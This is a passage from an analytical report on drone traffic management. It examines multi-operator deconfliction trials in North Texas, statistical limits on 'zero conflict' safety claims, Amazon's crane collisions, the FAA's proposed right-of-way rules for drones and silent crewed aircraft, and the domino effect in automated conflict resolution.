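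In the simple pair model, even the lower end of ASTM's safety estimate holds only if no more than about one flight in 200 goes badly astray. In the field test, flights departed from their plans about ten times as often as that in New York, and more often in Virginia and Texas. If every departure had made the plan worthless, about 10 per cent of pairs in New York and about 25 per cent in Virginia and Texas would have had no protection. The true figures were probably much lower, since a flight that finishes a little late may endanger nobody, but the FAA's results do not separate trivial departures from serious ones.

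ASTM requires suppliers to warn each other within five seconds. New York met that limit in 95 per cent of cases, but the other site did not. At 72 km/h, a drone covers about 150 metres in 7.3 seconds and nearly 1.7 kilometres in 84 seconds. The FAA says the longest delays may reflect faults in the data collection or the network. Even so, warnings that usually arrive in two seconds but occasionally take a minute are a poor basis for avoiding another drone in flight.

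The field test did not measure how close drones came to each other. The FAA concluded that the standard should work among several suppliers and that further progress depended on real operations.

### The North Texas evaluation

By 2023, several delivery companies wanted to serve the same suburbs of Dallas and Fort Worth. That year the FAA added the risk of collisions between drones to its safety policy, according to *MAAP*, Unmanned Airspace's summary of a report by Virginia Tech's drone test centre. Operators with overlapping routes then had to address that risk, and they could do so through the North Texas evaluation.

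Wing and Manna, another delivery company, made the first shared flights in June 2024, and the supplier ANRA Technologies handled Manna's plans. *One year on* (Butterworth-Hayes, 2025) reports that the FAA accepted Wing's and Zipline's use of the service in July 2024, and DroneUp's and ANRA's that November. By mid-2025 the programme had 13 industry participants and supported flights in five states. Flytrex and Wing began overlapping deliveries near Dallas in May 2025 and described them as the first sustained commercial use of such services by several operators.

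Participants must pass software tests and simulations before they fly in shared airspace. They also sign an agreement on data sharing and disputes. One committee handles administration and new members, and another decides on technical changes, according to Virginia Tech's *First management system for drone traffic soars* (2025). The first version offered two services, detecting conflicts between plans and aggregate conformance monitoring, which checks an operator's record over many flights.

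Crewed aircraft around Dallas generally have to broadcast their positions by ADS-B, and drone operators use those signals to avoid them, as ANRA's founder Amit Ganjoo explained in Commercial UAV News' *A Closer Look at the Dallas-Fort Worth UTM Key Site* (2024). Many other sites lack this advantage, so success around Dallas is weak evidence of success in places where helicopters may not broadcast.

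Butterworth-Hayes found that the first year passed without a major safety incident. Some suppliers failed to meet their performance requirements during qualification, and their system failures spread and stopped the wider network from authorising new flights. Participants described these cases as very rare and quickly resolved, but they weaken the claim that a federated network has no single point of failure. A supplier cannot rule out a conflict with a flight whose details it cannot fetch, so one company's fault can keep other companies' drones on the ground. The FAA's field test had already revealed a gap in availability arbitration, the procedure for establishing whether a supplier is out of service.

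This kind of failure is safe because it prevents flights instead of letting them take off unchecked. But it makes the service less dependable for companies that promise to deliver a meal in a few minutes.

Accounts differ on how automatic the system was. Flytrex and Wing said in May 2025 that their software adjusted flight paths without manual coordination. CNA's *Enabling UTM Airspace Equity Using an Agent-Based Model* (2025), a study for the FAA, describes operators in Dallas resolving conflicts manually, case by case, in fairly light traffic. CNA may have been describing an earlier stage or other participants. If people did resolve the early conflicts, the record from that period is weak evidence of how the software would perform in heavy traffic.

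### What Flytrex and Wing counted

In June 2026, Flytrex and Wing announced that the system had grown to thousands of automatically deconflicted flights a month without any airspace conflicts, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Results are in from the first US automated UTM service* (2026). The data covered January and February 2026 in two delivery zones, around Little Elm and Wylie. In Wylie, a Wing site is 1.36 miles (2.2 kilometres) from the centre of Flytrex's area.

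The companies made about 8,000 deliveries in the two zones. Both companies flew at the same time on 30 of 31 active days, and their operations overlapped for more than ten hours a day. Daily traffic more than tripled between January and February. The companies said the system had deconflicted every operational intent, with "zero airspace conflicts".

The 8,000 figure is the number of deliveries in shared zones, so it does not show how many drones came near one from the other company. If the deliveries were spread evenly over 31 days, ten hours a day and both zones, each zone had about 13 an hour. If each flight took ten minutes, about two drones would be over each zone at any moment. The busiest hours in February must have been well above this average, but traffic was still far below the hundreds of drones that worry designers.

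The announcement does not define "conflict" either, and the word has had several meanings in these trials:

| Source | What counts as a conflict |
|---|---|
| NASA's demonstration | Two plans overlap and the operators have not agreed to it |
| ASTM's standard | Two plans share any point in space while both are open |
| CNA's study | Two plans overlap on the map at the same time, whatever their heights |
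| In flight | Software predicts that two drones will lose the required separation |

The companies' reference to operational intents suggests that they were counting overlaps between accepted plans. If so, the software should produce a count of zero, because it rejects any plan with a forbidden overlap. The result is still useful. In NASA's demonstration, 5 per cent of flights had unresolved conflicts, mostly because of errors in suppliers' software, so thousands of commercial flights without such an error would be a real improvement. But a count of overlaps between plans would not show whether the drones followed them.

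The result would be stronger evidence of safety if the companies meant that no two drones came too close in flight. They would then need to state what distance counts as too close, such as 50 metres, and describe how they checked the recorded tracks. The announcement gives neither detail, and it comes from two companies assessing their own service. McNabb (2026), in *Flytrex and Wing Report Zero Airspace Conflicts for Multi-Operator Drone Delivery*, notes that the Flytrex manager who called it "a proof of concept for the entire industry" is co-chair of the evaluation's technical committee.

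### What zero events can prove

Even if the most favourable reading is right and no two drones came dangerously close in 8,000 deliveries, the true rate could still be above zero. A rare event may well not happen in a limited number of trials.

Let p be the chance of an event on each delivery, and suppose that the deliveries are independent. The chance of seeing no events in n deliveries is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

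To find the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with the record, set this chance to 5 per cent. Then np = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so

95 per cent upper bound on p ≈ 3/n

For 8,000 deliveries the bound is 3/8,000, or about one in 2,700. At that rate, there would still be a 5 per cent chance of completing all 8,000 without an event, and 4,000 deliveries a month would produce an event roughly every three weeks.

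Even this bound is optimistic, because the deliveries were not independent. The drones used the same software and the same few depots, often in the same weather. A fault that appears only in strong winds might affect 50 flights on one afternoon and none for the rest of the winter. If we treat each day as one independent trial, 31 days without an event rule out only event rates above about one day in ten.

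More flying will lower the bound, but slowly. To rule out a rate above one in 10 million per delivery, companies would need 30 million deliveries without an event. Reinaldo Negron, Wing's head of UTM, told CANSO in 2026 that overlapping drone operations had reached 100,000 flights a month. At that pace, 30 million flights would take 25 years.

### How many conflicts would there have been anyway?

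The 3/n bound is an upper limit on the rate of events with coordination in place. Estimating how much coordination helped also requires E, the number of events expected without it. If the record contains no events, the 95 per cent upper bound on the risk ratio is about 3/E.

| Events expected without coordination (E) | Chance of seeing none without coordination | Improvement that a record of zero would show |
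|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | None |
| 3 | 5% | Some, but possibly very little |
| 30 | Practically zero | At least tenfold |
| 300 | Practically zero | At least a hundredfold |

A perfect record of keeping drones apart could be very convincing evidence for advance planning if it came from a busy junction, but it is almost worthless if it came from two companies whose drones would hardly ever have met anyway.

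The simple conflict model from the first section shows how uncertain E is in this case. Suppose each company kept one drone in the air over each zone for ten hours a day on 30 days, for a total of 600 hours. If the drones flew at 72 km/h on random headings, at the same height, over 25 square kilometres, they would have passed within 50 metres of each other about 220 times. A record of zero would then show that planning had cut such passes at least seventyfold. But if the two companies normally cruised at heights 30 metres apart, nearly all of those passes would have been harmless, and a record of zero would be almost no evidence that planning worked. Flytrex and Wing have not published the heights, the routes or the number of plans that their software had to change.

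The number of changed plans would help, but it is not the same as E. In the earlier example of two crossing deliveries, the plans conflicted even though the drones would have passed about 106 metres apart. Counting every changed plan as a prevented collision would greatly exaggerate the benefit.

### Accidents outside the plan

On 1 October 2025 two Amazon delivery drones hit the same crane near Tolleson, Arizona, about nine minutes apart. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), America's accident investigator, wrote a factual account of the first collision that does not state a probable cause. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent website, republishes the account.

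| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:30 | The mobile crane arrives at the building site |
| 06:58 | Amazon's ground crew scans the area for obstacles and finds none |
| 07:30 to 08:00 | The crane goes up |
| 09:47 | The first drone leaves on a route about 200 feet (61 metres) above the ground |
| 09:49 | The first drone hits the boom |
| About 09:58 | A second drone hits the crane |

The crane stood about 2 kilometres from the depot and was roughly 197 feet (60 metres) tall. Amazon's crews normally scanned the area in the morning and around midday, so a crane that went up after the first scan could go unnoticed for hours. The collision substantially damaged the first drone, and its battery caught fire on the ground. The second drone was also substantially damaged, according to the investigators' text in Adam Report (2025). Nobody was hurt. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Resume Drone Deliveries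 Near Phoenix After Crashes* (2025) reported that Amazon paused deliveries in the area and said the next day that it would resume them that Friday.

Exchanging flight plans with other drone companies could not have prevented the first collision, because cranes do not file them. Broader traffic management might have prevented it if an authorised organisation had declared a restriction around the crane. One recommendation from the FAA's field test was to include more local safety information in the system. Someone would still have had to report the crane before 09:47, and Amazon's software would have had to act on the report. A sensor on the drone that detected the boom in time would have made a report unnecessary.

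The second collision was easier to prevent. The first drone hit the crane less than two minutes after leaving the depot. If the second flew the same route at the same speed, it left at about 09:56, seven minutes after the first collision. A rule to hold all departures along a route when a drone disappears there would have kept the second drone on the ground, provided Amazon's system detected the loss. Both drones belonged to Amazon, so it would not have needed to exchange data with other companies.

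In November 2025 another Amazon drone clipped a cable in Waco, Texas, causing minor damage. The FAA investigated, but the NTSB decided not to, according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*. Comparing flight plans would not have helped here either. An obstacle map detailed enough to include a thin cable might have, and so might a sensor able to detect one.

FLYING also mentions collisions among the problems in Amazon's earlier testing. Failures during one company's own tests are weak evidence about whether rival companies' plans keep their drones apart. The crane and cable accidents did not involve drones from two companies colliding in the air, which is what plan sharing is meant to prevent.

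That is mildly encouraging, but accident reports are a poor way to count near misses, because two drones that pass 10 metres apart leave no wreckage and have nobody on board to report it. The Waco case also shows that investigators do not look into every accident that causes damage.

### Data that would settle the question

The FAA intended from the start to use North Texas for this purpose. Its November 2023 slides, *UTM Key Site Operational Evaluation*, listed checking the safety case for conflict detection as one aim of data collection. In January 2025, Xue and colleagues at NASA still listed as an open question whether strategic deconfliction alone could meet the target level of safety.

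Analysts could answer much of this question by counting near misses, which are far more common than collisions. Operators would need to publish the recorded tracks of all their drones in a shared zone, or give them to an independent analyst. The analyst could then count how often drones from different companies came within 50 metres of each other, for example, and how often they entered the smaller near-miss volume that Weinert and colleagues proposed. A rate per hour of shared flying would be better than a rate per delivery.

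The tracks would also show how often drones left their volumes, by how far and for how long. The analyst could then distinguish a drone that landed ten seconds late from one that crossed another company's route, which was not possible in the field test. The analyst would also need wind data. NASA's *Simulation Studies of 4D Volume-based Pre-departure Strategic Deconfliction under Wind Uncertainty* (2025) varied the wind, the size of the volumes and the demand for deliveries, and the analyst could use real tracks to check whether such simulations are realistic.

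An analyst could estimate E without switching coordination off. Suppliers would save each operator's first requested plan, before any change to avoid another flight. The analyst could then replay those plans, with realistic errors in timing and position, and count how often the drones would have come too close. Comparing that count with the close passes in the real tracks would give a risk ratio for planning. The analyst would also need an estimate of how many drones in the area did not take part.

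Drones have probably already flown enough to test ASTM's hundredfold estimate. If one flight in 100 would have had a close pass without coordination, 30,000 uncoordinated flights would be expected to produce 300 close passes. A record of zero over the same number of coordinated flights would therefore support the estimate. At the rate Negron gave, 30,000 flights take about nine days.

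## Who gives way when a crewed aircraft does not broadcast its position?

Recorded tracks can show how close two delivery drones came to each other, but not how close either came to a glider that doesn't broadcast its position. Someone has to detect the other aircraft in time to move. Groups representing pilots want every drone flown beyond visual line of sight to carry or use equipment that can detect aircraft that don't broadcast. Much of the drone industry wants pilots to carry a transmitter instead. The FAA mostly sided with the industry in its August 2025 proposed rule, and that decision became one of the most disputed parts of the proposal.

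### Which aircraft are silent

US regulations require ADS-B Out mainly around busy airports and at higher altitudes. The main areas are Class A, B and C airspace and the airspace within 30 nautical miles (56 kilometres) of the busiest airports, according to GAO. Over much of the country, a helicopter at 300 feet is outside these areas, so its pilot can legally fly without ADS-B Out.

Some pilots cannot install an ADS-B transmitter. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association told the FAA that at least 17,000 crewed aircraft in the United States have no electrical system to power one (AOPA, 2025). The total number of aircraft that do not broadcast must be higher, because other owners have electrical power but no transmitter. Some of these owners told their associations that they did not want the authorities to track them or use the data to enforce noise rules. Federal law prevents the FAA from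 opening a non-criminal investigation based on ADS-B data alone, but allows it to use the data once an investigation has begun for another reason.

Government aircraft may also fly without broadcasting their position. The FAA can let crews on sensitive police, intelligence, security or defence missions switch off their transmitters, even in controlled airspace. Congress has barred the agency from requiring some military aircraft, such as fighters and bombers, to carry transmitters.

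Pilots have no reliable electronic means of detecting drones, which the FAA generally bars from transmitting on ADS-B. Drones broadcast Remote ID, a short-range signal designed to help police identify them. A researcher told GAO that some Remote ID beacons reach far enough to warn a pilot, but others that meet the same FAA standard reach only a fraction of that distance. Pilots also cannot rely on drone traffic management, which the Experimental Aircraft Association, quoted by General Aviation News (2025), calls "strictly a drone-to-drone service".

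### Cameras, microphones and radar

GAO asked people in the industry how well a drone operator can find other aircraft with the equipment now available. Their answers were descriptions, with few measurements:

| Method | Range | Weight on the drone | Weather and surroundings | Finds silent aircraft? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADS-B In | A few miles, according to one operator | A receiver, or nothing if the receiver is on the ground | Hills block the signal, and jamming can corrupt the positions | No |
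| Cameras | Not stated | Some, unless they stand on the ground | Clouds interfere, and birds can look like aircraft | Yes |
| Microphones | Not stated | Adds size and weight | Wind and road noise interfere, so quiet, remote places suit them best | Yes |
| Ground radar | Short, according to one person | None | Works day and night, but is hard to move | Yes |

Several commenters on the proposed rule said that equipment for detecting aircraft that do not broadcast their position was prohibitively expensive. GAO gives no prices, and an operator's cost would depend heavily on how it uses its drones. One radar could cover many drones around a single depot, but a company inspecting hundreds of miles of pipeline would need a sensor that travels with the drone.

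The FAA has approved each of these methods for at least one operator, although most of the waivers use ADS-B In. One company combines ADS-B In with microphones, and its drones turn away automatically when either detects an aircraft. Another combines ADS-B In with ground radar. The FAA has therefore accepted that drones can detect aircraft that do not broadcast their position well enough for some operations, but two approvals are weak evidence that the same equipment would work everywhere.

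The Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent department, told GAO that ADS-B alone is not a reliable way for drones to detect and avoid other aircraft. GAO recommended that the FAA estimate the costs of its long-term plans for drones to communicate with and avoid other aircraft, and define the roles and milestones missing from those plans. The department agreed, but the recommendation doesn't cover who should yield in the meantime.

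### How much warning a drone needs

The earlier example of a drone descending to avoid a helicopter left out the time needed to react. With the helicopter again flying at 60 metres a second and the drone approaching it at 20, they close at 80 metres a second while the drone's system confirms the detection and chooses a response. The drone then stops moving forward and descends at 5 metres a second. It has to be far enough below the helicopter before the horizontal distance between them becomes too small:

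detection range needed = 80 × delay + 60 × descent time + smallest horizontal distance allowed

To stay well clear, the drone must finish its 15-second descent of 76 metres before the helicopter is within 610 metres. With a five-second delay, it must detect the helicopter about 1.9 kilometres away (400 + 912 + 610 metres). Avoiding only a near mid-air collision requires a shorter detection distance, because the drone needs to be just 30 metres lower when the helicopter is 152 metres away.

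| Delay before the drone descends | Range needed to avoid a near mid-air collision | Range needed to stay well clear |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds (automatic) | 0.9 km | 1.9 km |
| 15 seconds (a person decides) | 1.7 km | 2.7 km |

A drone that receives the helicopter's ADS-B signal from three miles (4.8 kilometres) away has enough warning in all four cases. With a camera that detects helicopters at 1 kilometre, only the automatic drone would avoid a near mid-air collision, and neither drone would stay well clear. A drone too low to descend that far would need more warning, because it would have to move sideways.

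### What the FAA proposed in August 2025

For flights under Part 108, the FAA proposed to reverse the current rule that small drones give way to every other aircraft. Part 108 drones would have "presumptive right-of-way over manned aircraft", in the words of the FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), the notice that later reopened the proposal for comment. It lists four exceptions. The drone would have to yield if the crewed aircraft is:

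- broadcasting its position through ADS-B Out or an approved alternative device
- in Class B or C airspace, which surrounds the busier airports
- taking off or landing at an airport or heliport
- over a Category 5 area, the FAA's highest class of population density

A separate provision covers shielded areas, such as the air within 50 feet (15 metres) of power lines, railway tracks, bridges and pipelines. Drones would have priority there even over aircraft that broadcast their position, according to the National Agricultural Aviation Association's *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025). AOPA reads the proposal the same way, but points out that the FAA says so explicitly only in its explanation, not in the text of the rule.

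The proposal also sets out where a drone must be able to detect silent aircraft. Comparing those places with the right-of-way rule shows how each party is meant to find the other:

| Crewed aircraft | Where it is | Who yields | How that party would detect the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcasting | Outside shielded areas | Drone | By receiving the broadcast |
| Silent | In Class B or C, or over a Category 5 area | Drone | With a sensor able to find silent aircraft |
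| Silent | Taking off or landing elsewhere | Drone | No such sensor required |
| Silent | Anywhere else | Crewed aircraft | By eye |
| Either | In a shielded area | Crewed aircraft | By eye |

At a small airfield outside Class B and C airspace, a drone would have to yield to aircraft that its operator is not required to be able to detect. The operator could keep its routes away from the airfield, and the FAA's *Fact Sheet BVLOS* says that drones would not be allowed to interfere with airport operations or traffic patterns. A medical helicopter landing on a road would be harder to plan around. It might not qualify for the exception either, since a road is neither an airport nor a heliport.

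### The case for making silent aircraft yield

Any drone with a receiver can detect an aircraft within range that carries a transmitter. To find an aircraft without a transmitter, each drone operator needs cameras, microphones or radar. Putting that equipment on the drone makes it heavier, and a drone company told GAO that a heavier drone would do more damage in a collision.

Also, requiring a drone to give way to an aircraft it cannot detect changes nothing in flight. The FAA's proposal would at least give pilots a reason to make their aircraft detectable. The agency considered requiring ADS-B Out for all crewed flights below 500 feet but decided that the cost made this "not tenable", according to AOPA's *Proposed drone rule seeks right-of-way changes*. Instead, it plans to set requirements for a cheap portable transmitter that pilots could carry to keep their right of way. The transmitter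 would need no power from the aircraft, so glider and balloon pilots could use it too.

In 2022 an FAA advisory committee had recommended a similar rule. Aviation Week's *Viewpoint*, an opinion article supporting that recommendation, argues that it would affect few pilots, since most crewed aircraft are not allowed to fly below 500 feet except near airports. AOPA replies that many do fly there, including crop dusters, seaplanes, emergency helicopters and aircraft inspecting power lines. Both may be right, because low flights can be a small share of all crewed flights and still account for nearly all the encounters with drones.

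Equipment makers have a commercial interest in the outcome. uAvionix, which makes avionics, told the FAA that it supports portable transmitters and that some of the proposed requirements to detect aircraft that do not broadcast their position are not economically scalable.

### Can a pilot yield to a drone too small to see?

The pilot of an aircraft that does not broadcast its position would have to find the drone by eye. At a closing speed of 80 metres a second, a pilot who spots it 1 kilometre away has 12.5 seconds before they meet. At that distance, a drone one metre wide looks about a ninth as wide as the full moon, often against a background of trees or houses. At 300 metres it looks just over a third as wide, but the pilot has less than four seconds left. A drone on a collision course also hardly moves across the windscreen, which makes it harder to notice.

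AOPA cites a 2017 study by Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, which modelled pilots flying near airports at 60 to 160 knots (111 to 296 km/h). It estimated that a pilot's chance of seeing a small drone was far below 50 per cent in every case, and well under 10 per cent for drones like those many hobbyists fly. These figures may understate the chance of seeing some Part 108 drones, which could weigh up to 1,320 pounds (599 kg) and would have to keep anti-collision lights on. But they are a serious problem for a rule that relies on the pilot to avoid a small delivery drone.

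The FAA had raised a similar objection itself, telling GAO that the advisory committee's recommendation did not account for low-flying aircraft without ADS-B, or for police and defence aircraft that had switched it off, and that giving way was a challenge for these aircraft. The FAA's own proposal adds exceptions for busy airspace, airports and dense cities, but a police helicopter flying over a suburb without broadcasting its position could still have to give way to a drone.

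Some pilots could not avoid a drone even if they saw it. The US Hang Gliding and Paragliding Association told the FAA in 2022 that drones can be much faster and more manoeuvrable than its members' aircraft. AOPA objects that the proposal would favour a drone that can stop and hover, although existing right-of-way rules favour the less manoeuvrable aircraft. AOPA would accept drone priority in a few cases, such as a highly visible drone hovering beside a structure it is inspecting.

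Another objection is that pilots might not know which rule applied. A pilot crossing a city could pass from a Category 5 area to a less populated one in moments, with no visible boundary. AOPA asks how the FAA would mark these areas on charts. It also asks when a departure ends, since a pilot who has right of way while climbing out of an airfield could lose it at some undefined point.

NAAA, which represents crop-dusting pilots, considers shielded areas the most dangerous part of the proposal for low-flying crews. The FAA describes these areas as places "where no manned aircraft are expected to operate", but AOPA and other aviation groups said in a joint statement that many crewed aircraft operate safely within 50 feet of the structures there. The drone industry's argument for less separation near power lines depends on helicopters staying away from them. Most helicopters may do so, but crews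 inspecting a line or spraying the field beside it have to fly there.

AOPA reports that the coalition includes helicopter and aeroplane pilots who fight fires, spray crops and fly medical missions, as well as balloonists and parachutists. It argues that drone companies, as the newcomers, should pay for equipment that detects every crewed aircraft, just as owners of crewed aircraft have paid for earlier equipment requirements. Whether that is fair is partly a political question. A more basic safety problem is that in some encounters neither the drone nor the crewed aircraft's pilot would be likely to detect the other. Making the pilot legally responsible might then settle who was at fault after a collision, but it would do little to prevent one unless it persuaded the pilot to carry a transmitter.

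### Collisions and near misses so far

The National Transportation Safety Board told GAO in October 2024 that there had been 37 investigations of drone incidents in the United States since 2006. It later said that five of the incidents were mid-air collisions between a drone and a crewed aircraft.

The small number of confirmed collisions, five in about 18 years, does not predict what would happen under the proposed rule, because most drones in those years were supposed to stay within sight of an operator who had to give way. The count also leaves out any collision the board did not investigate, and GAO does not say whether the five crewed aircraft were broadcasting.

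Near misses would provide more data, but pilots can report only the drones they notice. AOPA says it knows of numerous drones that came within feet of crewed aircraft, usually unseen until the last instant, and that some of the drone operators had observers on the ground. It does not give a total or the number of flights needed to calculate a rate. Analysts could get better data by placing ground radar at a few busy delivery sites and comparing its tracks of aircraft that do not broadcast their position with the drones' own records.

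### A broadcast mandate, portable beacons or better sensors

The FAA counted about 3,100 comments on the whole proposal, and more than half of them discussed right of way. The docket entry on the Federal Register's web page for the notice (FAA, 2025) shows 1,025,014 comments, which is probably the source of AOPA's figure of more than a million. The FAA doesn't explain the difference, but the larger total may include copies submitted in bulk.

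On 28 January 2026 the agency reopened comments for 14 days, only on right of way and electronic conspicuity, which means making an aircraft detectable by having it broadcast its position. By then, commenters had suggested three main alternatives to the proposal: making crewed aircraft broadcast at low altitude, getting cheap beacons to their pilots, and requiring drones to detect everything.

Requiring all crewed aircraft to broadcast their position would be the simplest rule for drone operators, and some commenters told the FAA that it was the only workable way to reduce the collision risk. But it would impose the cost the FAA had already rejected, and transmitters sometimes fail. Congress would also have to change the law to cover the military aircraft that are now exempt.

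Portable beacons are more popular. AOPA supports them as one layer of protection, and most of the people GAO interviewed favoured a cheap portable ADS-B device. The FAA and industry have tested prototypes that are lighter and cheaper than current equipment. But the FAA's 2024 tests found that such a device could lose signal strength in a cockpit, depending on where the pilot mounted it, which way it pointed and how the aircraft was built, and that these losses could multiply.

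Suppose a beacon can reach a drone 5 kilometres away in the open, and each of those three factors halves the power of its signal, leaving an eighth. In open air, range falls with the square root of power, so the beacon now reaches about 1.8 kilometres, just short of the 1.9 kilometres the automatic drone needed to stay well clear of the helicopter. If a person had to decide, that range would barely be enough for the drone to avoid a near mid-air collision.

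Pilots might also have to wait a long time for an approved device. The FAA has written a standard for one kind of beacon, the Traffic Awareness Beacon System, but at the time of GAO's review no manufacturer had produced it, partly because of development costs. The portable ADS-B devices do not meet the requirements for controlled airspace and would need approval from the Federal Communications Commission. In the reopened comment period, the FAA asked which suitable devices already existed, how soon others could reach the American market, whether they could keep the pilot anonymous, and whether they should warn the pilot of a fault. Without a warning, a pilot whose beacon had failed would lose right of way unknowingly.

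AOPA wants the FAA to delay any rule that relies on beacons until pilots can buy them, and to help pay for them. Reliable Robotics, a company developing large uncrewed aircraft, also suggested rebates for ADS-B Out, according to AIN (2026). AOPA says the proposed beacons would send their signals directly to other aircraft and not to the FAA's ground stations, so it wants a receiver on every drone flown beyond visual line of sight. An operator might be able to use its own receiver on the ground instead, but only within range of the beacon.

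Requiring drones to detect every aircraft would protect pilots who cannot or will not broadcast, but the FAA seems unconvinced. In its January notice, the FAA says that commenters who preferred this option offered no solutions to the practical problems others had raised.

Beacons and sensors can also work together. Suppose, for illustration, that drones always receive a working broadcast, and that pilots see one drone in ten in time to avoid it. The share of encounters in which neither party detects the other then depends on how many aircraft broadcast and how many silent ones the drones can find:

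| Crewed aircraft that broadcast | Silent aircraft that drones detect | Encounters in which neither detects the other |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | None | 18% |
| 95% | None | 4.5% |
| 80% | 75% | 4.5% |
| 95% | 75% | 1.1% |

With these numbers, persuading three-quarters of silent pilots to carry a beacon helps as much as fitting drones with sensors that detect three-quarters of silent aircraft. The better choice would then depend on cost and on how close each comes to its promised performance in real cockpits and bad weather. Neither GAO nor the FAA's January notice gives the figures needed to compare them.

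### Whether the final rule settles it

The final rule went to the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs on 10 July 2026. A few days later, Harrison (2026) wrote in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*, for the helicopter association VAI, that its contents were not yet public. The rule was still under review in early December, and Ryan could describe only the proposed right-of-way provisions that month, so it is unclear whether the FAA has kept the presumption in favour of drones.

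DroneXL (2026) argued in June that reversing right of way was the real reason for the delay. The January reopening, which was limited to this dispute, gives that claim some support, but the FAA also had hundreds of pages of other provisions to finish. Until a final rule takes effect, small drones flying under Part 107 must still give way to crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position.

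## How much traffic can automatic conflict resolution handle?

A drone that gives way to a helicopter may turn into the path of another drone, which then has to move too. In light traffic the second drone nearly always has room, but in heavy traffic its manoeuvre may force a third to move. Weinert and colleagues found that ACAS sXu cut near misses by 95 per cent, but that result, like most of the evidence for avoidance in flight, comes from encounters between two aircraft. Such encounters cannot show how often one manoeuvre sets off another.

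Researchers have reached different conclusions about whether methods that work for two aircraft still work for many. The Modified Voltage Potential (MVP) method, which steers a drone away from the predicted closest point, has been "surprisingly efficient" in simulations of extremely dense traffic, according to a review by Hoekstra and Ellerbroek (2021), *Aerial Robotics*. But *Decentralized Air Traffic Management for Advanced Air Mobility* (2021) describes a resolution method that kept three aircraft apart in every run but sometimes failed with four. Even with three, it could leave them in a livelock, in which aircraft keep reacting to each other without making progress. The other methods in that study coped with four. Both findings can be right, because a method can do well on average and still fail in some traffic arrangements.

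### The domino effect

The domino effect parameter (DEP) measures how many conflicts avoidance adds. Researchers simulate the same traffic twice, once with aircraft that ignore each other and once with aircraft that avoid each other, and count the conflicts:

DEP = (conflicts with avoidance / conflicts without avoidance) − 1

A conflict counts even if the aircraft then resolve it.

Suppose a simulation produces 40 conflicts when no drone reacts. When the drones do react, 12 of the 40 never arise, because one of the drones has already turned away from something else, but the manoeuvres create 24 new conflicts. The total is 40 − 12 + 24 = 52, and the DEP is 52/40 − 1 = 0.3, so avoidance has increased the number of conflicts by 30 per cent. A negative DEP means that avoidance removes more conflicts than it creates. In the Metropolis simulations, the DEP was negative in the Layers design but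 reached about 0.5 in Full Mix.

Why conflicts multiply is explained by Sunil, Ellerbroek and colleagues (2017), in *Modeling Airspace Stability and Capacity for Decentralized Separation*. An aircraft checks for conflicts along the stretch of air ahead of it. When it turns, it has to check a new stretch, which may contain another aircraft. Let b be the average number of new conflicts that each conflict causes. One original conflict then leads to b more, those lead to b² more, and so on:

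1 + b + b² + … = 1/(1 − b)

If b is 0.1, avoidance adds only 11 per cent to the number of conflicts. At 0.5 it doubles the number, and at 0.9 it multiplies it by ten. As b approaches 1 the chain never ends, and every aircraft is in conflict all the time. Since b grows in proportion to the traffic, there is a density at which it reaches 1:

theoretical maximum density ≈ 1/(S × k)

S is the required separation, and k is the extra distance an aircraft must check for each conflict. With MVP, k is only slightly more than the distance the aircraft flies during its look-ahead time, because the manoeuvres are small.

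Sunil and colleagues tested the model in 600 simulation runs with up to 1,000 airliners over a square 500 nautical miles (926 km) wide. All the aircraft flew direct routes at the same height. With a required separation of 2.5 nautical miles, the capacity predicted by the model was close to the value they fitted to the simulations. When they doubled the separation, the prediction was almost 53 per cent below the fitted value. That fitted value was doubtful, because in dense traffic the manoeuvres pushed aircraft out of the simulated area, where the software deleted them before they could cause more conflicts.

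They suggest that the model can give a first estimate for urban traffic with smaller separations. For drones flying at 72 km/h at one height, with a separation of 50 metres and k equal to the look-ahead distance, it gives these results:

| Look-ahead time | Theoretical maximum (drones per km²) | Conflicts added at 1 drone per km² | At 10 per km² | At 29 per km² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 100 | 1% | 11% | 41% |
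| 15 seconds | 67 | 2% | 18% | 77% |
| 30 seconds | 33 | 3% | 43% | 670% |
| 60 seconds | 17 | 6% | 150% | Over the maximum |

The 100-drone example has a density of one drone per square kilometre, at which the domino effect hardly matters. The last column corresponds to a forecast for drone deliveries over Paris in 2035. Spreading the drones over several heights would lower the density at each one, and drones can also stop and hover, which the model does not include. But depots and junctions are much busier than average, so the domino effect could start there first.

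A usable limit would be well below the theoretical one. *The effect of a layered airspace concept on conflict probability and capacity* compared the traffic limits set by safety, stability and efficiency, and found that safety was the most restrictive because conflicts and losses of separation rose steeply with traffic.

### Four methods in the same traffic

The Paris forecast of more than a million drones per 10,000 square nautical miles appears in *Analysis of Conflict Resolution Methods for Manned and Unmanned Aviation* (Ribeiro, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra, 2019). The researchers' computers could not simulate that many, so they ran 12,000 to 16,000 over the same area, at most about 0.5 per square kilometre. The drones were small quadcopters flying at 300 feet, with a required separation of 50 metres, a look-ahead time of five minutes and no wind.

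They compared MVP with three alternatives. One calculated every speed and heading that would avoid all nearby drones at once, and another had drones exchange proposed manoeuvres until they agreed. In the third, a central station picked the best-scoring path from a limited set of new ones.

All four methods created secondary conflicts, and they created more as traffic increased. MVP had the fewest losses of separation at every density and the smallest detours. Ribeiro and colleagues think small detours help because a drone that makes a large detour uses more airspace and disturbs more neighbours.

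This is good evidence that MVP works better than the methods it was tested against, but the highest density tested was only about a sixtieth of the Paris forecast. The results also disagreed with earlier ones. In another team's simulation, for instance, 48 drones that negotiated stayed safely apart in 22 square nautical miles (75 square kilometres). Each team had used its own scenarios, so nobody could tell whether the method or the traffic caused the difference.

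### Three kinds of control over Vienna

Metropolis II, a European project that reported in 2022, compared planning, avoidance in flight and a mixture of both in the same city. *Metropolis II*, by Veytia, Badea and colleagues, describes simulated deliveries and emergency flights in a cylinder of air 8 kilometres wide and 500 feet (152 metres) high over Vienna. Drones had to follow the streets in the centre but could fly over buildings elsewhere, except in closed areas.

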